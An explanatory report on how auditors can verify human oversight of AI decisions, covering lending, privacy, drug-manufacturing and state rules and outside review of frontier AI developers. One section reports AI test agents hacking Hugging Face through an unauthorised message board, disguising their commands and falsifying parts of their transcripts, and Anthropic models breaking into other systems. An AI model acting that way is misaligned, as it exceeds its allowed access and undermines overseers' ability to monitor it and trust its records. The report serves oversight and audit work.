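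The ruling shows the risk of relying on a description of the review process when the dispute is about particular people. It concerned what Uber could prove and does not establish that the employees never opened the files, since a civil court decides on the evidence and arguments the parties put forward. Another court might also weigh similar evidence differently.

If a refused applicant brought the same claim against the lender, relying on the credit policy would leave the lender in roughly Uber's position. Osei's record for application 20871 would be far more useful, because it documents what she did in that case. The lender would also want her training record and proof that she had the authority to grant the loan. Unlike in the Uber case, the lack of a conversation with the applicant might matter little if the payslips answered the question.

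### California's test for a human reviewer

California defines human involvement more precisely. Under regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency, a business is using "automated decisionmaking technology" if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A human reviewer prevents this only by meeting three conditions:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
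- The reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for those decisions. Businesses must notify people in advance, explain the technology's role on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

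A business whose reviewers meet all three conditions avoids these duties, so it has a reason to claim that they do. An auditor can test knowledge and authority with system-level evidence, such as training records and permissions. To test whether reviewers analysed the relevant information, the auditor needs evidence of what they did in each case. The definition doesn't prescribe a record of that analysis, so the business has to decide how to prove that it took place.

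The lender might not have to apply this test to its loans even if it operated in California, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law covers. That includes much of the information lenders hold about their customers.

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems, along with other personnel records, for at least four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum. If the lender used AI to screen applicants for an underwriting job, it would have to keep the AI's output for at least those four years. The output could show what the AI recommended but not whether a manager had considered it.

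### The warning letter to Purolea

Drug regulation is stricter and requires a designated unit to approve particular documents. The US drug regulator applied this requirement to AI in its April 2026 letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, the drug maker mentioned earlier for its unreviewed AI-written documents. The trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist reports that the letter is believed to be the first enforcement action to cite the misuse of AI as a manufacturing violation.

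Inspectors visited the Michigan factory in October 2025. The AI-written documents included master production records, which are the templates for making each batch. The FDA found that the company violated 21 CFR 211.22(c) by failing to review the documents for accuracy and compliance. That rule makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

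The company had also distributed drugs without first showing that its manufacturing process reliably made the product as intended, a step called process validation. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. A reviewer who relied on the same agent to learn the law would have missed the omission too. An auditor should therefore check whether reviewers know enough to notice what an AI-written document leaves out.

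If Purolea resumed production with AI's help, it would need proof that its quality unit had cleared each document. The letter doesn't specify what the record of clearance should contain, but other FDA rules do for some documents. 21 CFR 211.186, for example, requires one person to prepare, date and sign each master production record and a second person to independently check, date and sign it.

The FDA also rejected the company's reply to the inspection because it lacked supporting documents or adequate evidence of corrective action.

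The letter is a limited precedent for AI. The FDA listed many other violations, including insects in the factory and drugs released without tests for harmful microbes, so the case doesn't show how it would treat a well-run manufacturer that overlooked one AI-written page. The company had already stopped production before the FDA sent the letter. The duty to approve procedures is also older than the AI agents, so a manufacturer whose employees wrote the same documents without AI would still need its quality unit's approval.

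### When an ordinary approval will do

Oregon's state government sets lighter requirements for its own use of AI. Under its *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), human review is complete when a responsible person confirms that the output is factually correct and appropriate, and is willing to stand behind it. Each use of AI needs written requirements for what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval.

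A separate log of reviews and a process to audit it are necessary only "if deemed appropriate". Existing approvals are often enough, such as signing off a document, sending it or closing a ticket. If an employee uses AI to draft an internal memo and then emails it, the sent email can serve as the record of approval.

This saves staff from documenting the same decision twice, and it produces some event-level evidence, since the email has a sender, a time and a final text. But it has the same weakness as any other sign-off, and the email wouldn't contain the AI's draft unless the employee kept it.

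Under the guidance, riskier uses call for more review as well as more paperwork. For a low-risk internal document, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. For repetitive work, such as using AI to turn scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough. Higher-risk uses need a more detailed account of the risks, the safeguards and the required review.

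A loan refusal has serious consequences for the applicant, so the lender would be unwise to treat the sending of the letter as proof that a person reviewed it. The lender could reasonably accept that proof for a low-stakes document, such as an AI-drafted agenda for a staff meeting.

### The requirements compared

The table separates the oversight that each set of rules requires from the proof it expects, because the two are often at different levels.

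| Rules | Oversight required | Proof required | Main level of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | People can oversee the system, and the deployer assigns competent staff with authority | Quality management documents, technical documentation, and logs kept for at least six months | Policy and system |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | Two people separately verify each match, with exceptions | A log that identifies both | Event |
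| EU code on AI-generated content, Commitment 4 | Human review or editorial control before publication | For most signatories that use the exemption, a policy and a named responsible person | Policy |
| GDPR and UK data protection law | Meaningful involvement, if the organisation denies that a decision was solely automated | No fixed record of each review, but the organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance | Event, if someone disputes a decision |
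| California privacy regulations | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | No fixed record of each analysis in the definition | System, and event if someone disputes a decision |
| US drug manufacturing rules, as applied to Purolea | The quality unit reviews and clears AI-written procedures and specifications | Approval by an authorised person, with two signatures for master production records | Event |
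| Oregon state guidance | A responsible person checks the output and stands behind it | Written review requirements and often an existing approval, with a log where appropriate | Policy, with some event-level evidence |

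## What can outsiders inspect at the leading AI developers?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also use them internally as agents that write code and run experiments. An auditor can ask whether people oversee those agents, and who decides that a model is ready for release. The three levels of evidence described for the lender apply here too. Event-level evidence would be a record that a named person approved a release, reviewed an agent's action that monitoring software had flagged, or granted an exception to a rule. Outsiders can read much of the policy-level evidence and some of the system-level evidence, but developers publish very little at the event level.

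### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's policy for severe risks. It typically describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it will add if a model reaches a threshold. Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* lists three frameworks that were current in mid-2026: version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

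A framework, like the lender's credit policy, gives an auditor a standard to check practice against if it is precise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers had published fuller frameworks, but that they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. An auditor can't tell whose approval to look for if the framework doesn't make clear who decides.

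The standard can also change between audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop biological and chemical weapons. An auditor needs the version of the standard that applied on the date of each decision.

A developer may also have more than one framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic supplemented its main policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, an auditor who tested only the compliance framework could find no breaches and learn nothing about how Anthropic oversees its internal agents.

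### What risk reports describe, and what they can miss

Developers publish system-level evidence in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, and in risk reports, which assess the danger that remains. Anthropic's August report describes how the company reviews a model before using it internally, monitors internal use and reviews code changes. To learn whether the pre-use review worked for a particular model, an auditor would also need that model's dated review record and the names of the people who approved it.

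In its August report, Anthropic also disclosed a failure that it had left out of its February report. The Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). A setting meant only for Anthropic's employees had switched off both the biological weapons filters and the logging on platforms where contractors give feedback on the AI. The fault lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected 133 million conversations. Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts and found no clearly malicious use. It had not treated these platforms as a source of risk in the February report, so outsiders could not have learned of the gap by reading it.

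### What METR has seen

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, does much of the outside checking. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, uses the term "confirmation" for outside assessments in which the assessor examines how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In a 2025 pilot, it read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May, it reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026).

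Two more reviews covered the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk that models act against their developer's intentions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered automated research again.

| Review | Access | Limits | Conclusion |
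|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March, sabotage | Unredacted report, other internal materials and written answers | Readers of the public report can't see the redacted parts | Risk very low but not negligible, with several weak supporting claims |
| METR, May, automated research | Report including five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft internal review and written answers | Readers can't see the five passages | The section did not adequately support its conclusion |
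| Jurkovic and colleagues, October, misalignment | Only the internal version of the risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither | In thezvi's summary, risk low but method open to question |
| METR, November, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Catastrophic risk low, but the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

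The reviewers relied on more than Anthropic's evidence when they agreed that risk was low. In March, METR wrote that it was more confident in this conclusion partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

These reviews mainly test an argument about risk. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes a different kind of review, in which an outsider assesses whether a developer is following its own framework. METR came close to this in its November review, when it asked whether models had crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds. A full compliance review would also check what the framework required next, who was responsible for it and whether that person did it.

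METR has also tested safeguards directly. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, but the results cover only the attacks they tried.

### Transcripts of agents are not records of oversight

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI let two employees of the nonprofit METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised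 message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. Earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions other than what the report notes. METR did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication and did not check its claims.

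The transcripts record in detail what the agents did, such as when an agent joined the attack, but they don't document human oversight, such as whether an alert reached an OpenAI employee or what that employee decided. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents hacked through several systems over two months without anyone realising what they were doing. To find out why nobody noticed, an auditor would need the monitoring alerts, the staff rota and the record of who closed each alert.

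The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Some agents had worked out how to disguise the commands they ran, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators also had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that this analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

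A developer can discover gaps in its evidence while preparing it for an outsider. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. The first search, like an incomplete list of the lender's letters, had left out relevant records.

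Anthropic engaged METR to investigate cybersecurity incidents involving Claude for an initial eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The terms let METR see transcripts from outside the incident period and let employees share confidential information.

### Reviewers with employee-level access

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

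Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

Reviewers with METR's access could test human oversight by drawing a random sample from a list of flagged agent actions and asking who reviewed each one, when, and what that person saw. The access alone is not evidence that anyone has done this.

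A voluntary accord may lead more developers to hire outside reviewers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes six companies' commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an independent auditor or evaluator is to assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended (their operating effectiveness). But the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so one company's auditor could sample individual decisions while another's might only read descriptions of the controls.

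### Proposed levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders to verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover a company's products, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings.

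AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the better outside assessments that developers already commission. AAL-2 and AAL-3 give auditors progressively deeper access and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

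Assurance levels measure how far readers can trust an audit, but they also affect which of the three levels of evidence an auditor sees:

- An AAL-1 auditor would mostly see policies and system-level evidence, such as test results, and perhaps a few decision records that the company had selected.
- At AAL-2, deeper access to the organisation should let the auditor choose which release decisions or exceptions to examine.
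- An AAL-3 auditor could compare those records with other internal sources instead of accepting the company's list as complete.
- An AAL-4 auditor would need to follow decisions as they happen and hold evidence that the company can't alter.

*Frontier AI auditing* concludes that there is not yet a reliable way to confirm developers' claims independently. METR's employee-level access, which came nine months later, partly addresses that problem at one company. The paper also recommends a body to oversee AI auditors, as the PCAOB oversees financial auditors.

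### What the law opens to inspection

Three sets of rules apply specifically to developers of the most capable models. They are separate from the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems.

| Rules | What the public can read | What authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers' safety frameworks, and reports on new models with summaries of their risk assessments | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days |
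| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers' safety frameworks and similar information about models | Incident reports within 72 hours, with a new office in the state's financial regulator overseeing developers |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary to deal with the risks | Signatories' unredacted frameworks, and a report on the risks and safeguards of each model that poses systemic risk |

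Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. It must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. The law doesn't require an independent audit or give the public a right to see who approved a release.

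California's definition of an incident also limits what authorities learn. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model hacked another company without hurting anyone, its developer would usually have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would count any loss of control.

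The EU code calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find qualified evaluators. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself or appointing experts to do so, and imposing fines. It could use these powers to ask for the record of a release decision, though the public might not see that record.

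### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most openly about trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

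Some of the evidence outsiders need may also be a trade secret. In November METR estimated, after about 11 weeks of access to internal data, that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. METR's right to disclose whether its findings depend on redacted information partly addresses this problem, because readers at least learn that a gap exists.

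Access also creates a security risk, since each additional person who can see a secret makes a leak more likely. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key to publicly available models and later probed METR's infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Such incidents are a reason to restrict where reviewers work and what they can copy, but a weaker reason to refuse access altogether, because reviewers can read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises.

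Outside reviews also require money and staff time. Anthropic has said working with METR required significant science and engineering support, and METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. Checking human oversight could be much cheaper than testing models. An auditor checking whether 59 flagged actions each had a recorded human review would need a complete list of the actions, the review records and someone to explain them, but no computing credits.

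Even generous access leaves a question about independence, because developers choose their reviewers. METR takes no payment for these assessments and stands by the conclusions of its report on OpenAI. But it acknowledged that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic invited METR rather than having a regulator send it.

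## What can an auditor conclude from each kind of evidence?

Even with good evidence, an auditor can claim too much. If the lender's software held back every unapproved letter in a test on 1 December, the auditor can report that result but cannot conclude from it that underwriters reviewed every refusal that year. Professional standards reduce this risk by requiring auditors to state whether an opinion covers a date or a period, and how much work they did to reach it.

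### Opinions about a date and about a period

In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether an organisation had suitably designed controls on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, gives the usual period as 12 months, with a range of six to 18.

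METR, the nonprofit that reviews AI developers, has a Type 1 report on the platform it uses to test models. In the *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), the audit firm Insight Assurance concluded that METR's security controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 to meet its commitments, "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". The firm gave no opinion on whether the controls operated effectively. It also assumed that Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, had the necessary controls of its own. A Type 1 opinion on the lender would similarly cover whether its review could work if the underwriters carried out their role in it.

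Discourse, which hosts online forums, has a Type 2 report for June 2025 to May 2026 (Discourse, 2026). The audit firm Schellman tested Discourse's code changes much as an auditor would test the lender's refusals. It inspected the settings that block new code until someone has reviewed and approved it, then checked whether a sample of changes had been approved before release. Schellman found no problems in either test.

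Schellman concluded that Discourse's controls had operated effectively throughout the year. Its tests also found that staff had missed two of the four quarterly reviews of who could access the systems, and two of the four reviews of physical access to data centres. These findings are consistent with the positive opinion because that opinion is about whether the controls together gave reasonable assurance that Discourse met its security commitments. The PCAOB likewise accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations.

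A positive opinion of this kind would therefore not support the lender's claim that an underwriter reviewed "every" refusal. Someone who wants to know about one control has to read the test results, which a Type 2 report includes, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to Blanco and Best's written testimony on cybersecurity in health benefit plans. A refused applicant might never see those results, because SOC 2 reports are only for the organisation and others who know enough about its system, such as business customers and regulators.

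### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors also have to decide how much work to do. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information, such as a company's compliance with a law. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015) sets out two levels of assurance.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
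| Risk of a wrong conclusion | Acceptable, but higher than for reasonable assurance | Acceptably low |
| Typical work | More reliance on questions and comparisons of figures, fewer items, and little or no testing of controls | Assess the risks, evaluate the design of controls, confirm that they exist by more than asking, and test their operation where the conclusion depends on it |
| If something looks wrong | Do extra work until it is clear whether the claim is materially wrong | Reassess the risks and change the planned work |
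| Possible work at the lender | Interview the underwriters, compare monthly totals of letters and approvals, read a few files | Test the lock, match letters to approvals, repeat a sample of reviews |
| Form of the conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the lender's claim is materially wrong" | "In our opinion, the lender's claim is correct in all material respects" |

In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor examines less and will notice fewer problems, but readers can easily mistake the conclusion for confirmation that there are none. The standard therefore requires the report to summarise the work and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance isn't certainty, because auditors test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Under the standard, the level of assurance can't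 ordinarily be expressed as a number, so a 95% confidence level in one sampling test doesn't make the whole opinion 95% certain.

The level of assurance doesn't depend on whether the conclusion covers a date or a period. METR's report gives reasonable assurance, but only about design. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can also reach separate conclusions about different parts of a claim, each with its own level of assurance. At the lender, an auditor might give reasonable assurance that underwriters approved refusals before the letters went out, and limited assurance that they read the files.

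Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a vague claim doesn't become acceptable because the auditor does less work. It also matters who sets the criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the compliance benchmarks that platforms defined for themselves among the useful disclosures in the first reports. Without this disclosure, readers can't tell how demanding the test was. If the lender defined "review" as clicking "approve", an auditor could honestly give a positive opinion even if the reviewers read nothing.

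### The strongest statement for the lender

The statements below assume that the policy and the lock were in force all year and that the auditor has checked that the records are genuine.

| Evidence | Strongest statement it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | "The lender requires an underwriter to review every AI-recommended refusal before sending it." | Whether anyone does |
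| System only: a test on 1 December | "On 1 December, the software blocked every unapproved refusal that we tried to send by the routes we tested." | What happened on other days, and whether underwriters read the files |
| Event only: one record | "According to the lender's records, R. Osei approved the refusal of application 20871 on 14 October, after correcting the stated reason." | What happened to the other 39,999 |
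| Event only: 299 random letters, all with an earlier approval | "We are 95% confident that underwriters approved at least 99% of refusals before the letters went out." | How carefully they reviewed them |
| Policy and system, including staffing | "On 1 December, the lender had a suitably designed review, provided that the underwriters carry it out as required." | Whether they did |
| Policy, system and event: all 40,000 letters matched to approvals | "Throughout the year, authorised underwriters approved every refusal before the lender sent it, as its policy requires." | Whether the approvals caught errors |
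| All of these, with logs of the documents opened, repeated reviews and seeded errors | "Reviews took place throughout the year, and the underwriters caught most of the seeded errors (35 of 50)." | The exact catch rate for real errors, and whether the AI treats some groups unfairly |

An auditor can conclude more by combining the levels of evidence. A clean sample of 299 letters is still compatible with up to about 400 unapproved refusals, but a number that high is much less plausible if the auditor also knows that the lock worked and that nobody changed it during the year.

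The auditor should also be careful with "most" in the last statement. The 95% confidence interval for 35 of 50 lies entirely above half, so the auditor can add that the underwriters probably catch most errors of that kind. If they had caught 28, they would still have caught most of the seeded errors, but the interval would run from about 42% to 69%, so the auditor could not conclude that they probably catch most errors of that kind.

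When a control changes during the year, the auditor needs to draw separate conclusions about the periods before and after the change. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which US federal agencies follow, requires management to evaluate substantially different controls separately for the periods when each was in use. If the lender had installed the lock in July, a sample of letters from the autumn would give the auditor no evidence about the spring.

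### Four cases of mixed evidence

ISAE 3000 gives auditors three alternatives to a clean conclusion. In a qualified conclusion, the auditor accepts the claim "except for" a stated problem. An adverse conclusion means the claim contains errors that are material and pervasive. In a disclaimer, the auditor reaches no conclusion because there isn't enough evidence.

When there is a sound policy but no review records, the auditor can report what the policy requires, but not that anyone followed it. The auditor should first look for other evidence, such as underwriters' notes or emails. If there is too little, the auditor should usually disclaim a conclusion, because the reviews may have happened without being recorded. An adverse conclusion requires evidence against the claim of human review, such as system settings that sent letters automatically. If the policy also requires underwriters to record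 each review, the auditor can report the missing records as a breach of the policy.

Auditors sometimes give a positive opinion when the main evidence is a process. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) gives the result "positive with comments" for the Digital Services Act duty to inform users about out-of-court dispute bodies. X explains that the auditor recommended no measures because it acknowledged that X had defined processes for this duty. A reader can conclude that X had a process but can't tell how it worked for any particular user.

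**Good records with no policy.** The auditor may report that underwriters approved the refusals, but not that they complied with a policy. The audit needs another criterion, such as the lender's statement to its regulator. Standards differ on how serious the gap is. GAO requires agencies to document their control activities in policies because it considers documentation necessary for effective control. The PCAOB allows that smaller, less complex companies may have less formal documentation, and that an auditor can make up for this by combining questions with other tests. In either case, the auditor should warn the lender that underwriters could stop reviewing refusals without breaking any rule.

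Suppose the lock passes every test and the underwriters approved all 40,000 letters before they went out, but they catch only 10 of 50 seeded errors. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 11% to 33%. The auditor may give a clean conclusion on the lock and on the timing of the approvals, and an adverse conclusion on any claim that the reviews reliably catch errors. A single statement that "the human review control is effective" would mislead readers.

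The auditor should also report the cause. If a proper review takes 15 minutes and the underwriters have eight, the problem is the control's design, and training them would not fix it. GAO holds that a control can't operate effectively if its design is not effective. If the underwriters have enough time and still approve files without reading them, the problem is how they carry out the review.

The lender shows the auditor one case, Osei's excellent record on application 20871, and says that all its reviews look like this. The auditor may report only on that application, especially since the lender chose the case. Even if the auditor had picked it at random, a clean sample of one would rule out only deviation rates above 95%.

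The auditor would have learned more from a single bad case, because one refusal letter without an approval disproves the claim that every refusal was approved. The PCAOB notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. In a related piece in The Regulatory Review, Bouzoukas argues that a supervisor can learn something real by requesting one case, without auditing the entire system.

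If the lender refused to provide any other records, it would be restricting the scope of the audit, and the PCAOB's standard would require the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw. ISAE 3000 also permits a qualified conclusion if the possible effects are limited, but that would be hard to justify with 39,999 files missing. If the lender proposed the restriction before the work began, and the auditor expected it to lead to a disclaimer, ISAE 3000 would bar the auditor from accepting the job as an assurance engagement unless a law required the auditor to do so.

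### Should auditors demand more event-level evidence?

The main argument for event-level evidence is that people can check and dispute it. An applicant who sees Osei's reason, that repayments would take 47% of her income, can challenge that figure if it is wrong, which she couldn't do from a policy alone. *Rights Without Reach* (2025), by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that incomplete feedback and missing reference numbers made it nearly impossible for users of online platforms to follow up decisions or preserve evidence. Auditors also need individual records for other tests, since they can't repeat a review without knowing what the reviewer saw and decided.

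The most obvious objection is that keeping records takes time. If underwriters spent two minutes writing notes on each refusal, the notes would take about 1,330 hours a year, a sixth of their 8,000 working hours. That is a good argument against long notes, but software can record timestamps, version numbers and lists of opened documents without taking any of the underwriters' time.

Detailed records also let managers monitor individual staff. Giving managers only team totals reduces this monitoring. To find out whether the review works, an auditor needs the team's catch rate, not a ranking of its members.

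Adding ten boxes to the approval screen might also lead underwriters to tick them from habit and spend less time on the payslips. To check for this, the auditor can look for identical reasons pasted into many files and compare the catch rate for seeded errors before and after the change. If the rate fell, the new form may have made the reviews worse. Auditors who doubt the quality of reviews should therefore usually ask for a test of the reviewers before asking for more fields.

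The objection with the most force is that some faults are invisible in any single record. Suppose the lender refuses 50% of applicants from one district and 40% of financially similar applicants from elsewhere. No single file would reveal the gap. HateAid's suspicion that TikTok and X decide many cases automatically also came from a pattern, in this case highly standardised processing times. (Uniform times are only a clue, since a platform that released human decisions in batches could produce them too.)

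Event-level records can help reveal such patterns if the auditor analyses them together. But the lender's 40,000 refusal records would not be enough, because the auditor would also need the granted applications to calculate each district's refusal rate. The lender would have to keep comparable data on all its decisions, including those its policy doesn't require anyone to review.

In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, Matthew Arthurs, who writes books on AI and decision-making, imagines an insurer whose weekly decisions rise from 1,000 to 5,000 after it adopts AI, with no more reviewers than before. The insurer can still say that people review a sample, but a growing majority of decisions get no scrutiny. Arthurs therefore wants auditors to test the whole system of control, including who may decide what, whether errors cluster in particular groups, and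 what happens when performance drops.

In his example, a random sample of 100 decisions a week gives about as good evidence about 5,000 decisions as about 1,000, but much weaker protection, because the number of decisions that nobody checks rises from 900 a week to 4,900.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Higher stakes call for more evidence under the standards. The PCAOB bases the evidence needed for a control on the risk that the control will fail and the harm that would follow. Under ISAE 3000, a wrong conclusion may have such serious consequences for its users that only reasonable assurance is meaningful. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that US insurance regulators similarly expect controls to reflect the potential harm to consumers. Arthurs argues that no single percentage of outputs to review is right for every decision.

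For each use of AI, the lender could consider how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, whether the affected person would notice it, and whether the same error could recur across many cases. The answers might lead to a scheme like this:

| Use of AI | If the AI is wrong | Proportionate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the agenda for a staff meeting | Colleagues notice and correct it | A policy that makes the sender responsible |
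| Sorting customers' emails by department | Replies are late, but staff can forward the email | Tested settings and an occasional random sample |
| Recommending loan refusals | An applicant loses a loan and may not know why | A tested gate, a basic record of every review, repeated reviews, seeded errors, and a comparison of outcomes between groups |
| Recommending that the lender repossess a home | A family may lose its home before anyone finds the error | All of the above, plus written reasons and a second independent reviewer for every case |

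The last use needs the fullest records but would probably involve few cases, so the total work could be modest. The auditor might also read every case and so have less need for seeded errors.

The right amount of evidence can change during the year. Arthurs lists events that should trigger closer scrutiny, such as a new model, a jump in overrides, more complaints or unexpected differences between groups of customers. He also thinks an organisation that reduces its reviews should be able to show the evidence that justified the cut. If the lender replaced its loan model in June, the auditor would want new seeded errors based on the new model's mistakes, because underwriters who had learned to spot the old model's misread payslips might miss different kinds of error.
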